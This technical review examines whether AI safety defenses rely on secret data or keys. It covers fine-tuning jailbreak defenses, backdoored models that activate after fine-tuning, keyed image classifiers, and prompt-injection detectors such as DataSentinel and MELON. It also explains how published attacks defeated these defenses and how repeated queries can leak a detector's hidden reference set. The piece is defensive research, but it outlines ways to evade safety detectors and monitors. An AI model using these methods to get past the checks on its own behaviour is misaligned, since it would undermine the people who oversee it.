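Their defense, SafeHold, therefore trains on complete refusals. The provider chooses eight harmful prompts and writes one refusal text for all of them. Each training step minimizes

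$$L_{\text{user}} + 0.6\, L_{\text{first}} + 1.0\, L_{\text{refusal}}$$

For each prompt, let q(v) be the original model's probability that its answer starts with token v, and p(v) the current model's probability. Then L_first is the average over the eight prompts of

$$\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. L_refusal measures how unlikely the current model finds each successive token of the refusal text.

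Tian and colleagues trained five models on 300 examples, all harmful, then asked them for malicious code. The average attack success rate was 95.1% without a defense and 23.1% with SafeHold. It was 71.9% with only L_first and 43.3% with only L_refusal.

Safety Anchor scored 73.1% in this setup, much worse than the 5.7% in the original paper. Some of the difference comes from the benchmark. The same models complied with 52% of these requests before any harmful training, and Safety Anchor is only meant to preserve refusals that the model already has. It prevented about half of the damage. The conditions were also harsher because all the training data was harmful and the learning rate was 20 times higher. The provider sets the learning rate, so an attacker can't count on it being that high. The attack didn't use any knowledge of the anchors, so keeping them secret wouldn't have helped.

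*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses most of the provider's data before any customer fine-tunes the model. The provider trains the model to refuse harmful prompts. It also uses a set of harmful prompts with compliant answers to find a version of the model whose loss changes little after a small step toward compliance. Harmful customer uploads then have less effect at the start of fine-tuning.

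During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each example a weight. For a prompt x and the customer's answer y, the score compares how likely the model finds y with how likely it finds a generic refusal:

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(\text{refusal} \mid x)}$$

An example's weight is proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is its score and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, an ordinary example that scores 4 has about 55 times the weight of a harmful example that scores 0. Across four tasks, the average share of harmful answers fell from 33.6% to 7.0%, although it was still 24.2% on a set of open-ended instructions.

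Because the score doesn't use the provider's examples directly, an attacker who could see the model's probabilities could estimate how their uploads would score at the start of training without the private data. So for this part of the defense, hiding the probabilities probably matters more than hiding the data.

**Lookahead Defense.** The roles are different in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026). The attacker releases a model that behaves safely until someone fine-tunes it on harmless data, which activates hidden harmful behavior. The defender is the person who downloads and fine-tunes the model.

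Since the attacker has to make the model look safe at release, the defender can use that behavior as a reference. For each harmful input x, the defender records the model's response y and has the model write a harmless version x′ of the same input. Before each training update, the defense tries the update out and calculates two changes:

$$\delta = \ell_{\text{after}}(x, y) - \ell_{\text{release}}(x, y)$$

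$$\delta' = \ell_{\text{release}}(x', y) - \ell_{\text{after}}(x', y)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns y a low probability. A positive δ means that the safe response to the harmful input is becoming less likely. A positive δ′ means that the same response, often a refusal, is becoming more likely for the harmless version. The defense adds a penalty only when it predicts one of these changes. Lee and colleagues report that it reduced harmful actions by AI agents from as much as 93.9% to at most 14.2%, and harmful text from as much as 92.5% to at most 2.0%.

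### Do these defenses assume that the prompts are secret?

The fine-tuning defenses say less about secrecy than SAGE does.

| Defense | Source of the data in the experiments | What the authors assume about the attacker | Test against an attacker who knows the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Anchor | Public BeaverTails dataset; the paper prints all 24 candidate prompts | Trains on different prompts from the anchors | None |
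| SafeHold | Eight of the first 30 prompts in the public AdvBench dataset; the paper prints the refusal text | Controls the uploaded data, which is independent of the eight prompts | None |
| Antibody | Harmful examples based on BeaverTails | Uploads different harmful examples from the provider's | None in the main experiments |
| Lookahead Defense | Harmful inputs from public safety benchmarks; responses from the released model | Has to keep the model looking safe at release | None among the headline results |

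Assuming that the attacker's examples differ from the provider's is weaker than assuming that the attacker doesn't know the provider's examples. Researchers normally keep the two sets separate so that a defense can't succeed by memorizing the test. But an attacker who knew the provider's prompts could design an upload around them, and experiments with separate data don't show what would happen then. Experiments with public prompts don't show this either, because the simulated attackers could have looked up the prompts but didn't use them to design their uploads.

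Hiding which prompts the provider picked would add little protection, as with a reference set drawn from a public pool, because an attacker can prepare for all 24 of Safety Anchor's candidates or all 30 of SafeHold's. A provider could write new prompts and keep them private. But if Safety Anchor works because harmful questions lie close together, an attacker's own harmful questions would also lie near the private ones.

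### Which defenses depend most on secrecy?

These papers' main results don't measure how much secrecy helps, so any ranking of the defenses has to be based on how they work and what their authors assume.

Among the defenses that use private reference data, SAGE probably depends most on secrecy. An attacker with the extractor and the 22 images could calculate the exact vote on every poisoned image before submitting it. BackdoorAlign, a fine-tuning defense that relies on a secret string of tokens, may depend on secrecy even more, but its secret is a key rather than reference data and raises different questions.

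An attacker who knows what harmless traffic looks like can try to evade the traffic detector by choosing queries that match that traffic, and doesn't need the provider's pool to do so. In the one adaptive test, matching harmless traffic made the copied model much worse, and it would still do so if the pool leaked.

Safety Anchor and SafeHold seem to depend less on secrecy, because they achieved their published results with a few public prompts. Someone should still test them against uploads designed around those prompts. This would take little compute, since Lu and colleagues needed only 1,000 training examples per run and Tian and colleagues only 300. Antibody probably depends on secrecy about as much as these two or slightly less, because much of its protection is already in the model before a customer uploads anything.

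Lookahead Defense is the hardest to rank. It would come last because it requires no secret data and the attacker built the model that supplies the safe responses. But this attacker also controls the whole model before release. If they guessed which public benchmark the defender would use, they might be able to prepare for it more thoroughly than a customer who can only upload data.

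## What happens when the secret is a key or a hidden instruction?

Unlike a reference set, a random key is easy to replace, and similar data doesn't help an attacker guess it. Researchers have built defenses on keys since at least 2018, first for image classifiers and later for language models. Most successful attacks on these defenses never recovered the key, because the attacker didn't need it.

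### Image classifiers with secret keys

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually make one by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's output (the gradient), then changing the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. They need access to the internals of either the classifier or a surrogate network, since images that fool one network often fool another.

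The defense in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* tries to disrupt this calculation by shuffling pixels. The defender picks a random order for the 784 pixels of a small image, trains the classifier on images shuffled in that order, and shuffles every incoming image the same way. The order is the key, and it is one of 784! possible orders, or about 6,400 bits.

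The attacker in the paper knows the system's design and training data and sees the label for each image they submit, but nothing inside the system. On handwritten digits, gradient attacks pushed the error rate of ordinary classifiers to between 92% and 100%, while that of the keyed classifiers stayed between 9% and 18%. The paper leaves attacks that don't use gradients to future work.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, put the key at the network's output. They gave each digit a random string of 0s and 1s and trained the network to produce that string. The defense flags any image whose output matches none of the ten strings. The network caught or correctly labeled 94% to 99% of the attack images, and its accuracy on normal images fell only from 99.3% to 98.6%. But the attack images were designed to fool a network without the defense,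 so the test didn't include an attacker who adapted to it.

In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) trained networks to keep their activations (the numbers that pass between layers) within ranges that only the defender knows. An input that pushes an activation out of its range raises an alarm. The ranges serve as the key, and checking them takes almost no computation, which matters on cheap devices. In one comparison, the trap caught 99% of images from a simple one-step attack but only 14% from an attack that refines each image over several steps. Shumailov and colleagues say that such multi-step attacks can break the defense and that they only aimed to stop attacks that take little computation.

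Shuffling a whole image greatly reduces accuracy on color photos. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* therefore divides the image into small blocks and shuffles the values inside every block in the same secret order. A four-by-four-pixel block has 48 color values, so there are 48! possible keys, or about 203 bits. In the paper's adaptive tests, one attacker starts with a random key and adjusts it, using the classifier's accuracy as a guide. The defense withstood these searches.

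### Attacks that didn't need the key

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) broke the block-wise method without looking for its key. Their attacker had the training data and the classifier's trained weights, both of which the method's threat model allows. They trained a substitute for the secret shuffle, judging it only by whether the classifier then labeled the training images correctly.

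The substitute only had to produce a working classifier whose gradients the attacker could calculate, even if it didn't reproduce the real shuffle. The resulting images also fooled the real system, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 0%. Under one of the two standard limits on how much an attacker may alter an image, the other valid attacks had left accuracy at 69%, so a defender who ran only those would have thought the defense worked fairly well.

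Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defense called LINAC. It fits a small neural network to each image and passes that network's activations to the classifier. The key is a 64-bit number that determines the random choices in the fitting. None of the 100,000 wrong keys they tried gave the classifier more than 57% accuracy, compared with 93% for the right key.

But a substitute trained without the key reached 95% accuracy on ordinary images, slightly better than the real transformation. Attack images made with the substitute cut LINAC's accuracy to 35% under one limit and 61% under the other. LINAC therefore made attacks harder, though Rusu and colleagues don't claim that it is robust. Its protection seems to come from the transformation's complexity, since the attacker got a working classifier without the key.

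These attacks require the classifier's weights. A company that puts its model on phones or in cars can't easily hide the weights, but a provider that runs the model on its own servers can. The 2018 pixel-shuffling paper anticipated an attacker who trains a "bypass," and its defense relied on hiding the system's internals to prevent this.

Keeping the weights on a server doesn't stop an attacker who only sends queries. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledged that such attacks on the block-wise method don't need the key. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya tested one in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024). (Kiya also helped develop the block-wise method.) Their keyed model kept at least 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under gradient attacks made without the key, but Square Attack,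 which repeatedly alters an image and uses the model's answers to decide what to try next, reduced accuracy from 97.7% to 0.4%.

To fix this, they trained four models with four different keys and averaged the answers of three or four of them, chosen at random for each query. Accuracy under Square Attack rose to 76.5%. It was only 1.5% when all four models always answered, so the improvement came from the random choice, not the extra keys. There are only five ways to choose three or four models out of four, so an attacker could probably average away much of that randomness, as with the fresh random vectors.

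Having more possible keys doesn't necessarily help either. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, tested block-wise shuffling on a much larger collection of photos. They trained some of the defended models in full and others with LoRA, which takes less compute and adjusts only a small fraction of the weights. Their attacker trained a surrogate with a guessed key and used it to prepare the attack images.

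| Block width in pixels | Possible keys | Accuracy under attack, full training | Accuracy under attack, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 203 bits | 81.5% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 1,184 bits | 80.7% | 7.6% |
| 16 | 6,259 bits | 79.6% | 0.7% |

The LoRA model with the most possible keys gave almost no protection. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA training doesn't fully capture the shuffle. If so, models with different keys may remain similar enough for the same images to fool them. The fully trained models did well against surrogates, but the researchers didn't try the bypass attack on them.

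The keys did have one benefit, since an attack on one copy of a model often fails on a copy with a different key. *Sitatapatra* (2019), another keyed defense, aims for this. Anyone who can observe a copy's inputs and outputs can still attack that copy. A camera maker could give each bank its own key, although individual keys would be impractical for mass-market cameras that cost a few dollars. A provider that serves everyone from one model gains little from this benefit, because every attacker can query the model they want to fool.

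### A hidden signature that attacks reveal

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes a defense that keeps a signature secret instead of a key. During training, the defender plants weak spots called trapdoors, which attract anyone searching for adversarial examples. Images that exploit a trapdoor produce a characteristic pattern of activations, the signature, and the detector flags any input whose activations are too close to it.

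Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, first attacked the detector using knowledge of the signature. Detection fell to 0%, even with the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless images. Carlini then showed that an attacker who has the network but not the signature can estimate the signature. Because the trapdoors work by making ordinary attacks resemble the signature, the attacker can generate ordinary attacks and average their activations. Carlini reports that this also breaks the defense but gives no separate detection rate.

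The work took two and a half hours from the first look at the code. The developers responded by adding randomness and checking more layers. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) later evaded a version that ignores randomly selected neurons, and the developers confirmed the result.

### BackdoorAlign: a secret prefix for fine-tuned models

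BackdoorAlign protects a fine-tuning service and uses its key to strengthen a behavior. The attacker is again a customer who uploads harmful examples, which is cheap to do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, cite earlier work that did it to an OpenAI model with ten examples for less than $0.20. Their defense has four steps:

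1. The provider prepares 11 safety examples, each a harmful question with a refusal. Each question comes from a different category of harm.
2. It draws 150 random tokens and places them before the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) in each safety example.
3. It mixes these examples into the customer's data and trains the model. The customer's own examples don't have the prefix.
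4. Whenever someone uses the trained model, the provider adds the same 150 tokens before the system prompt, where the user can't see them.

The idea comes from backdoor attacks, but here the trigger (the prefix) makes the model refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the customer's harmful examples may even help the defense, because they show the model how to behave when the trigger is absent.

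They tested the defense against an upload of 100 harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful questions that the model answered without using any phrase from a list of typical refusals.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| The same, plus 11 safety examples without the prefix | 34.9% | 60.0% |
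| The same, plus 11 safety examples with the prefix | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The tests of SafeHold showed that counting refusal phrases can miss cases where a model refuses and then complies. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, which partly addresses this problem. The Llama model's average rating was 4.7 after the attack and 1.2 with the defense, close to the original model's 1.1.

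The defense helped less when the upload also contained 1,000 ordinary examples. When those examples were dialogue summaries, attacks succeeded 72.0% of the time without a defense, 22.6% with plain safety examples and 10.6% with the prefix.

The model has to learn to connect the prefix with refusing. When Wang and colleagues trained the Llama model with the prefix but ran it without the prefix, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the prefix to a model trained on safety examples without it barely lowered the rate, from 34.9% to 33.1%.

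These experiments provide little evidence on whether the prefix must be secret. When Wang and colleagues used Llama 2's public default system prompt as the prefix, attack success was 7.6%. It was four points lower with random tokens. Wang and colleagues think the model may learn an unusual string more easily as a trigger, so the improvement may not be due to random tokens being harder to guess.

Ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 already amount to about 150 bits, far too many to guess, yet attack success kept falling as the prefix grew to about 150 tokens. This also suggests that the attacks didn't succeed by guessing the prefix.

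Secrecy would matter against a customer who adapts to the defense. Wang and colleagues warn that someone who guesses the prefix could use it to break the link between the prefix and refusals, so they chose random tokens. Their main experiments don't include such a customer, and the attacker in the 7.6% test could have looked up the prefix but didn't use it. These figures therefore don't measure how much secrecy helps, which could be a lot. A customer might also weaken the link without knowing the prefix, if their examples taught the model to comply regardless of what comes before a question.

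The prefix meets the replacement condition for a key fairly well. The provider can draw a new one for every fine-tuning job with no extra effort, although changing it for an existing model requires retraining that model. Extraction is a bigger concern because the prefix is in the model's input for every customer request.

### Asking a model to repeat a secret

Many applications have a language model read emails, web pages or other text from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text so the model follows them instead of doing what the user asked. Known-answer detection uses a second model to check the text first. The provider instructs this detector to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the untrusted text. If the detector's answer doesn't contain the string, the provider flags the text, because something in it probably kept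 the detector from following the provider's instruction.

The string is typically seven random letters, which gives about 8 billion possibilities. The provider can draw a new one for every check, as in Carlini and colleagues' example of an acceptable secret.

DataSentinel, a 2025 version of this defense, trains the detector to be unusually easy to distract, so that it reacts to injected instructions even when they are subtle. It had near-perfect accuracy against existing attacks.

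Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, defeated DataSentinel with a handwritten attack that needed no access to the model's weights. Their attacker knew how the provider words its instruction but didn't know the secret string. DataSentinel's detection rate was below 13% for six of the seven kinds of injected task they tested, and as low as 1.5%. It detected 53.5% of the injections that asked for a summary, the task its developers had used in training. The applications' main models then carried out the attacker's task in up to 88% of cases.

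The attacker didn't need to know the string, because it was in the detector's prompt along with the attacker's text, which only had to get the detector to repeat it. The main model read the same text without the string and followed the attacker's other instructions. In a separate test with 500 random strings, the attack got the detector to output the string 94% of the time on average.

Choudhary and colleagues express the problem as a formula. The probability that the detector misses such an attack is

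$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

where ε₁ is the probability that the detector follows the provider's instruction and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the attacker's. Either way, it outputs the string. Suppose an ordinary model follows the provider 40% of the time and the attacker 50% of the time. It misses 90% of attacks. If training makes it more distractible and the figures become 5% and 90%, it misses 95%.

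DataSentinel's training had this kind of effect. It made the detector about 1% better on existing attacks and up to 88% worse on the new one. A longer string wouldn't have helped, because neither term in the formula depends on how hard the string is to guess.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also broke DataSentinel, as part of a study of 12 defenses for language models. They trained a model to propose attacks, using how well each attack worked as feedback. The defense failed in every case. The target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defense. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a way of doing the assigned one, so there was no obvious change of goal for the detector to find.

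### MELON: a second run with a hidden request

MELON protects AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages or changing files through software tools. It runs the agent once normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarize what the tools returned in the first run. If the agent still tries to take one of the same actions without the user's request, the instruction must have come from the text it was reading, so MELON flags that text.

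Nasr and colleagues first attacked MELON with an automated search that had no information about the defense. It succeeded 76% of the time because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful action in the normal run but not in the second one. They then gave the search full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. It soon found texts that made the agent behave differently when it was summarizing, and its success rate rose to 95%. Participants in a red-teaming competition, who tried to break defenses by hand, found another 69 successful injections.

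Keeping the whole defense secret gained 19 percentage points. Hiding only the replacement request can't gain more than that in the same test, since an attacker who knows everything should do at least as well as one who knows everything except the request. But the 76% came from a search that could try many texts and learn from the results. An attacker with only one attempt would probably do worse, and secrecy might then help more.

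### Could a different design fix this?

A provider could train the known-answer detector on examples of the new attack. Choudhary and colleagues doubt that this would work, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. The training would also have conflicting goals, because the detector has to follow injected instructions for the check to work but would have to ignore the ones that ask for the string.

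MELON could use a different hidden request for every run. That might stop attacks written for one particular request, but the search that succeeded 76% of the time had no access to the request.

Another option is to drop the secret and train an ordinary classifier to recognize injected instructions. Such a classifier can detect the attacker's text without obeying it, which removes the weakness specific to known-answer detection. But when Nasr and colleagues tested four of these filters, their search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. They caution against comparing defenses directly because the tests differed, but there is no sign here that MELON's secret gave it an advantage over PIGuard.

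Cryptographers can often show that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving a problem they have good reason to think is infeasible. Rusu and colleagues discuss theoretical work suggesting that image classifiers could have this kind of protection, but building one for real images was still an open problem when they wrote in 2022. The keyed classifiers above have no such guarantee. Their developers showed that the key was hard to guess, which doesn't rule out attacks that work without the key.

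For prompt injection, the more promising fix is to limit what a fooled model can do. Choudhary and colleagues describe defenses that restrict how data and commands can move through the application, on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions. For example, an assistant that can read email but has no permission to send it can't forward someone's bank statements, whatever instructions an incoming message contains. This protection needs no secret, but it also prevents the assistant from sending email when its user wants it to.

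## How much do a defense's answers reveal about its private data?

Attackers got past most keyed defenses without learning the key. If a defense uses a private reference set, they may also be able to learn what is in the set, because the detector calculates every verdict from that data and so reveals a little about it each time. The number of verdicts they need depends mostly on whether each one reflects a single nearby example or an average over the whole set.

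### Locating one reference example

The simplest case is a detector that has one reference example, known to be harmful, and flags every input whose embedding lies within a distance q of the example's embedding. In two dimensions, the flagged region would be a disc, and three points on its edge would determine its center (the example's embedding) and its radius (q). In d dimensions, it takes d + 1 points on the region's boundary to determine them.

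Call the hidden example's embedding c and the boundary points b₀ to b_d. Each boundary point is at distance q from c. Squaring these distances and subtracting the equation for b₀ from each of the others removes q and leaves

$$2(b_i - b_0)\cdot c = \lVert b_i\rVert^2 - \lVert b_0\rVert^2$$

These are d linear equations for the d coordinates of c. A computer can solve them almost instantly unless the boundary points all lie in a flat slice of the space. The distance from c to any boundary point then gives q.

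To find a boundary point, the attacker starts with one input that the detector flags and one that it passes. They test the point halfway between the two, then keep the half that contains the boundary. Twenty such queries shrink the gap to about a millionth of its original length. With 512-dimensional embeddings, the attacker needs 513 boundary points, which take 513 × 20 = 10,260 queries.

An attacker who has no idea where the example lies can't do much better with yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries at most one bit, and describing 512 coordinates and a radius to 20 bits each takes 10,260 bits. An attacker with similar data has less to learn. If the service returns the distance itself, the attack needs only about a twentieth as many queries, because the same subtraction works on any 513 inputs with known distances, with no search for the boundary.

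The invented detector has 10,000 reference examples and passes anything within 0.40 of one of them, so its boundary is made up of pieces of up to 10,000 spheres. Mapping them all this way could take about 100 million queries, plus a starting point near each sphere. The attacker in the earlier threat model could upload only 500 examples, enough for 25 boundary points. But someone with one harmful draft needs to find only one place where it passes, not map the whole boundary.

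### Why the count is too low for real attackers

The calculation assumes the attacker can send any list of 512 numbers. Real attackers send text or images, so they control those numbers only indirectly.

An attacker who doesn't have the embedding model can't write down the equations, because they don't know their inputs' embeddings. With the model, images are the easier case, because the attacker can blend a flagged image with a passing one in any proportion. As the proportion changes, the blend's embedding may follow a curve instead of a straight line, but the attacker can still search along the curve and calculate where it crosses the boundary.

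There is no text halfway between two sentences. An attacker can change one word at a time, but each change makes the embedding jump, and the boundary could be anywhere within the last jump. Twenty halvings might therefore locate the boundary only as precisely as four or five would if text were continuous.

Ordinary inputs may also vary much more in some directions than in others. If all the boundary points lie close to a 50-dimensional slice of the space, the attacker would learn roughly where the hidden example lies within the slice but very little about its other 462 coordinates, because small errors in the boundary points become large errors in those coordinates. This may not matter much if the attacker's own uploads also stay near the slice.

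So 10,260 gives a useful order of magnitude for one example under ideal conditions, but it doesn't predict how much effort a real attack would take. The measured attacks on deployed classifiers are better evidence of that.

### Learning hidden labels from a leaderboard

Other defenses, such as the detector for model copying, depend on averages over private data. The best-studied hidden dataset of this kind is the set of labels used to compute the leaderboard in a machine learning competition. Entrants submit predicted labels for a set of examples, and the organizer scores them against the hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant can raise their score without learning anything about the task.

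Suppose there are n hidden labels, each 0 or 1. A slightly strengthened version of the attack has three steps:

1. Submit k random labelings and learn only whether each is right on more than half of the hidden labels.
2. Flip every label in the labelings that fell short.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the k labelings.

A random labeling gets n/2 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. After the flipping, every labeling is on the better side of n/2, by an average of about 0.4√n labels. Any one of its labels is therefore correct with probability

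$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,000 hidden labels, that is 51.3%. The advantage is tiny, but the k labelings were drawn independently, so their votes add up. On a given example, the number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives the expected accuracy of the majority vote:

$$\Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

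where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. With 400 submissions against 1,000 labels, the accuracy is about 69%. With 1,000 submissions it is 79%, and with 4,000 it is 94%.

Blum and Hardt's version discards the labelings that score below 50% instead of flipping them. This leaves about half as many votes, so 400 submissions would give a score of 64%. Reporting less precise scores doesn't help much, because the attack still works if the errors stay below about 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden labels. The competition company Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which would interfere with the attack only if there were more than 10 billion hidden labels.

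The improvement disappears on new data. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final submission scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000, because the attacker had learned only about the labels the leaderboard used.

Ordinary competitors don't usually do this. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting, meaning that the submissions did about as well on other hidden data as their public scores indicated. Still, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated scoring as a slow leak. Its example is the ARC Prize, a competition on reasoning puzzles, whose organizers had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk. That is a lot of scores for 100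 tasks, although the formula above doesn't apply directly because the entrants weren't submitting random guesses.

### Answering only when something changes

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Most random labelings then reveal nothing new, and each new record makes the next one harder to reach.

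The Ladder works because there are few possible sequences of answers. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, there can be only about 20 improvements. A list of when each improvement happened and what the new score was describes everything the entrant has seen. By Blum and Hardt's formula, that list takes fewer than 600 bits even after a million submissions, compared with a million bits for a million separate yes-or-no answers.

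Later work found several ways around the Ladder:

- *Smaller steps.* In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), the attacker finds out which variable caused each jump in the score and builds a model from those variables. All ten variables it selected matched the hidden data purely by chance.
- *More accounts.* *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that an attacker can open a new account for each submission, so that there is never a previous best to beat. Blum and Hardt had suggested a stricter version that keeps one record per leaderboard position instead of one per account.
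- *More scores.* With several criteria, a submission can be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker's entry falsely came first in 49% of trials on average. When it revealed the scores by task of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on all tasks, this rose to 95%.

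The third finding could matter for a safety classifier that returns separate scores for categories such as violence, fraud and weapons. An attacker would learn more from those than from one overall score, though nobody in this work tested such a classifier.

Another drawback is the need for a large hidden set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* calculates that keeping the Ladder's error to 0.01 takes about a million hidden examples, but this figure comes from an upper bound, and the Ladder may do better in practice.

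*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes an algorithm, Thresholdout, for data analysts who test many ideas against the same hidden "holdout" set. Thresholdout compares an analyst's average on their own data with the average on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the analyst's own figure. Otherwise, it returns the hidden average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

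When Thresholdout returns the analyst's own figure, the analyst learns only that it was about right. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer therefore grows exponentially with the size n of the hidden set, as long as the number of mismatches grows more slowly than n².

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, using 10,000 hidden examples that each had 10,000 random variables and a random label. Without Thresholdout, an analyst who used the hidden set to help choose 500 variables and then measured accuracy on the same set got over 63%, when the true figure was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst didn't overfit to the hidden set.

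### What noise does

Adding noise to every answer is simpler than withholding answers. Suppose the leaderboard adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each score before comparing it with 50%. Some comparisons now come out wrong, so each vote is less informative. The expected accuracy of the majority vote falls to

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.8\sqrt{k/n}}{\sqrt{1+4n\sigma^2}}\right)$$

With 1,000 labels and noise of five percentage points, 400 submissions now give 56% instead of 69%. The table shows how many submissions it takes to get back to 69%.

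| Hidden labels | Submissions without noise | Submissions with noise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 4,400 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 404,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | about 40 million |

Ten times as many labels require ten times as many submissions without noise but almost a hundred times as many with it, so noise raises the number of safe queries from roughly n to roughly n². One labeling's advantage comes from chance variation of about 1/(2√n) in its score. This variation shrinks as the hidden set grows, while the noise stays the same size and so hides it better.

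Adding noise also helps protect the Ladder. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) found that noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly stopped an attack that worked very well against the original version. For n = 1,000 labels, that standard deviation is about nine percentage points, which would make many leaderboards useless for comparing good entries.

Noise has a worse side effect for a detector, because an attacker can resubmit a rejected draft until it passes. Suppose a harmful draft scores 0.45, above the invented detector's threshold of 0.40, and the provider adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The draft passes 16% of the time, so an attacker who submits it ten times has an 82% chance of getting it through at least once. A harmless upload that scores 0.35 also raises a false alarm 16% of the time.

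The provider could reuse the same noise for repeated uploads, but the attacker can get new noise by changing a word each time. The noise makes it harder to work out the reference set but easier to get a borderline upload past the defense. It helps overall only if the attacker needs many precise answers to succeed, and an attacker who already has a draft close to the threshold doesn't.

### Why noise can't protect the data forever

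*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gave the general result behind the n² figure. In its setting, an analyst asks what share of a population has some property, gets an answer based on n hidden examples, and uses it to choose the next question. An efficient algorithm can answer roughly n² such questions accurately by using differential privacy, which adds enough noise that the answers would be almost equally likely if any one example were missing.

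*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen statistical queries using n samples. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², which is roughly how many queries can be answered by adding noise. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

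The attack used in the proofs recovers nearly all the hidden examples by adapting a technique for catching film pirates. A studio gives each customer a copy with slightly different marks, chosen so that a pirated copy made by combining several customers' copies still identifies at least one of them. In the attack, the questions serve as the marks, and accurate answers identify one of the hidden examples. The attacker leaves that example out of later questions and repeats the process. Once only a few unknown examples remain, the answers depend on so little data that the attacker can easily find questions that get wrong answers.

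The invented detector has 10,000 reference examples, so n² is 100 million. For a set of 99, n² is 9,801. These figures show only how quickly small sets become vulnerable, because the theorems leave out constant factors.

The attack also assumes that the attacker has two big advantages. The attacker can ask about any property, including ones encrypted so that the algorithm can't evaluate them on examples outside its private data. The attacker also knows the distribution that the hidden examples came from. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) objects that someone who knows the distribution completely has little reason to ask about it. It shows that attacks are still possible without this knowledge, under somewhat stronger cryptographic assumptions.

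*Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023) studies classifiers that answer unlimited queries without exposing their data, and finds that they must draw on more than their original examples. Its solution is to keep updating the classifier with the queries themselves. A safety detector that did this would learn from attackers' uploads, and Liu and colleagues' results with a contaminated pool show that this can fail badly.

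### Finding what a detector can't see

An attacker who doesn't care which examples a detector holds may still use its answers to find inputs it misses. Computer scientists have studied this problem for linear sketches, which compress a long list of numbers x into a shorter one by multiplying it by a hidden matrix A. A program can estimate properties of x, such as its length as a vector, from the shorter list Ax.

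Because the sketch Ax is shorter than x, some changes to x don't affect the sketch. Someone who knows A can easily make a huge change of this kind. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) showed that someone who doesn't know A can do nearly the same, using only answers about whether each input is large or small.

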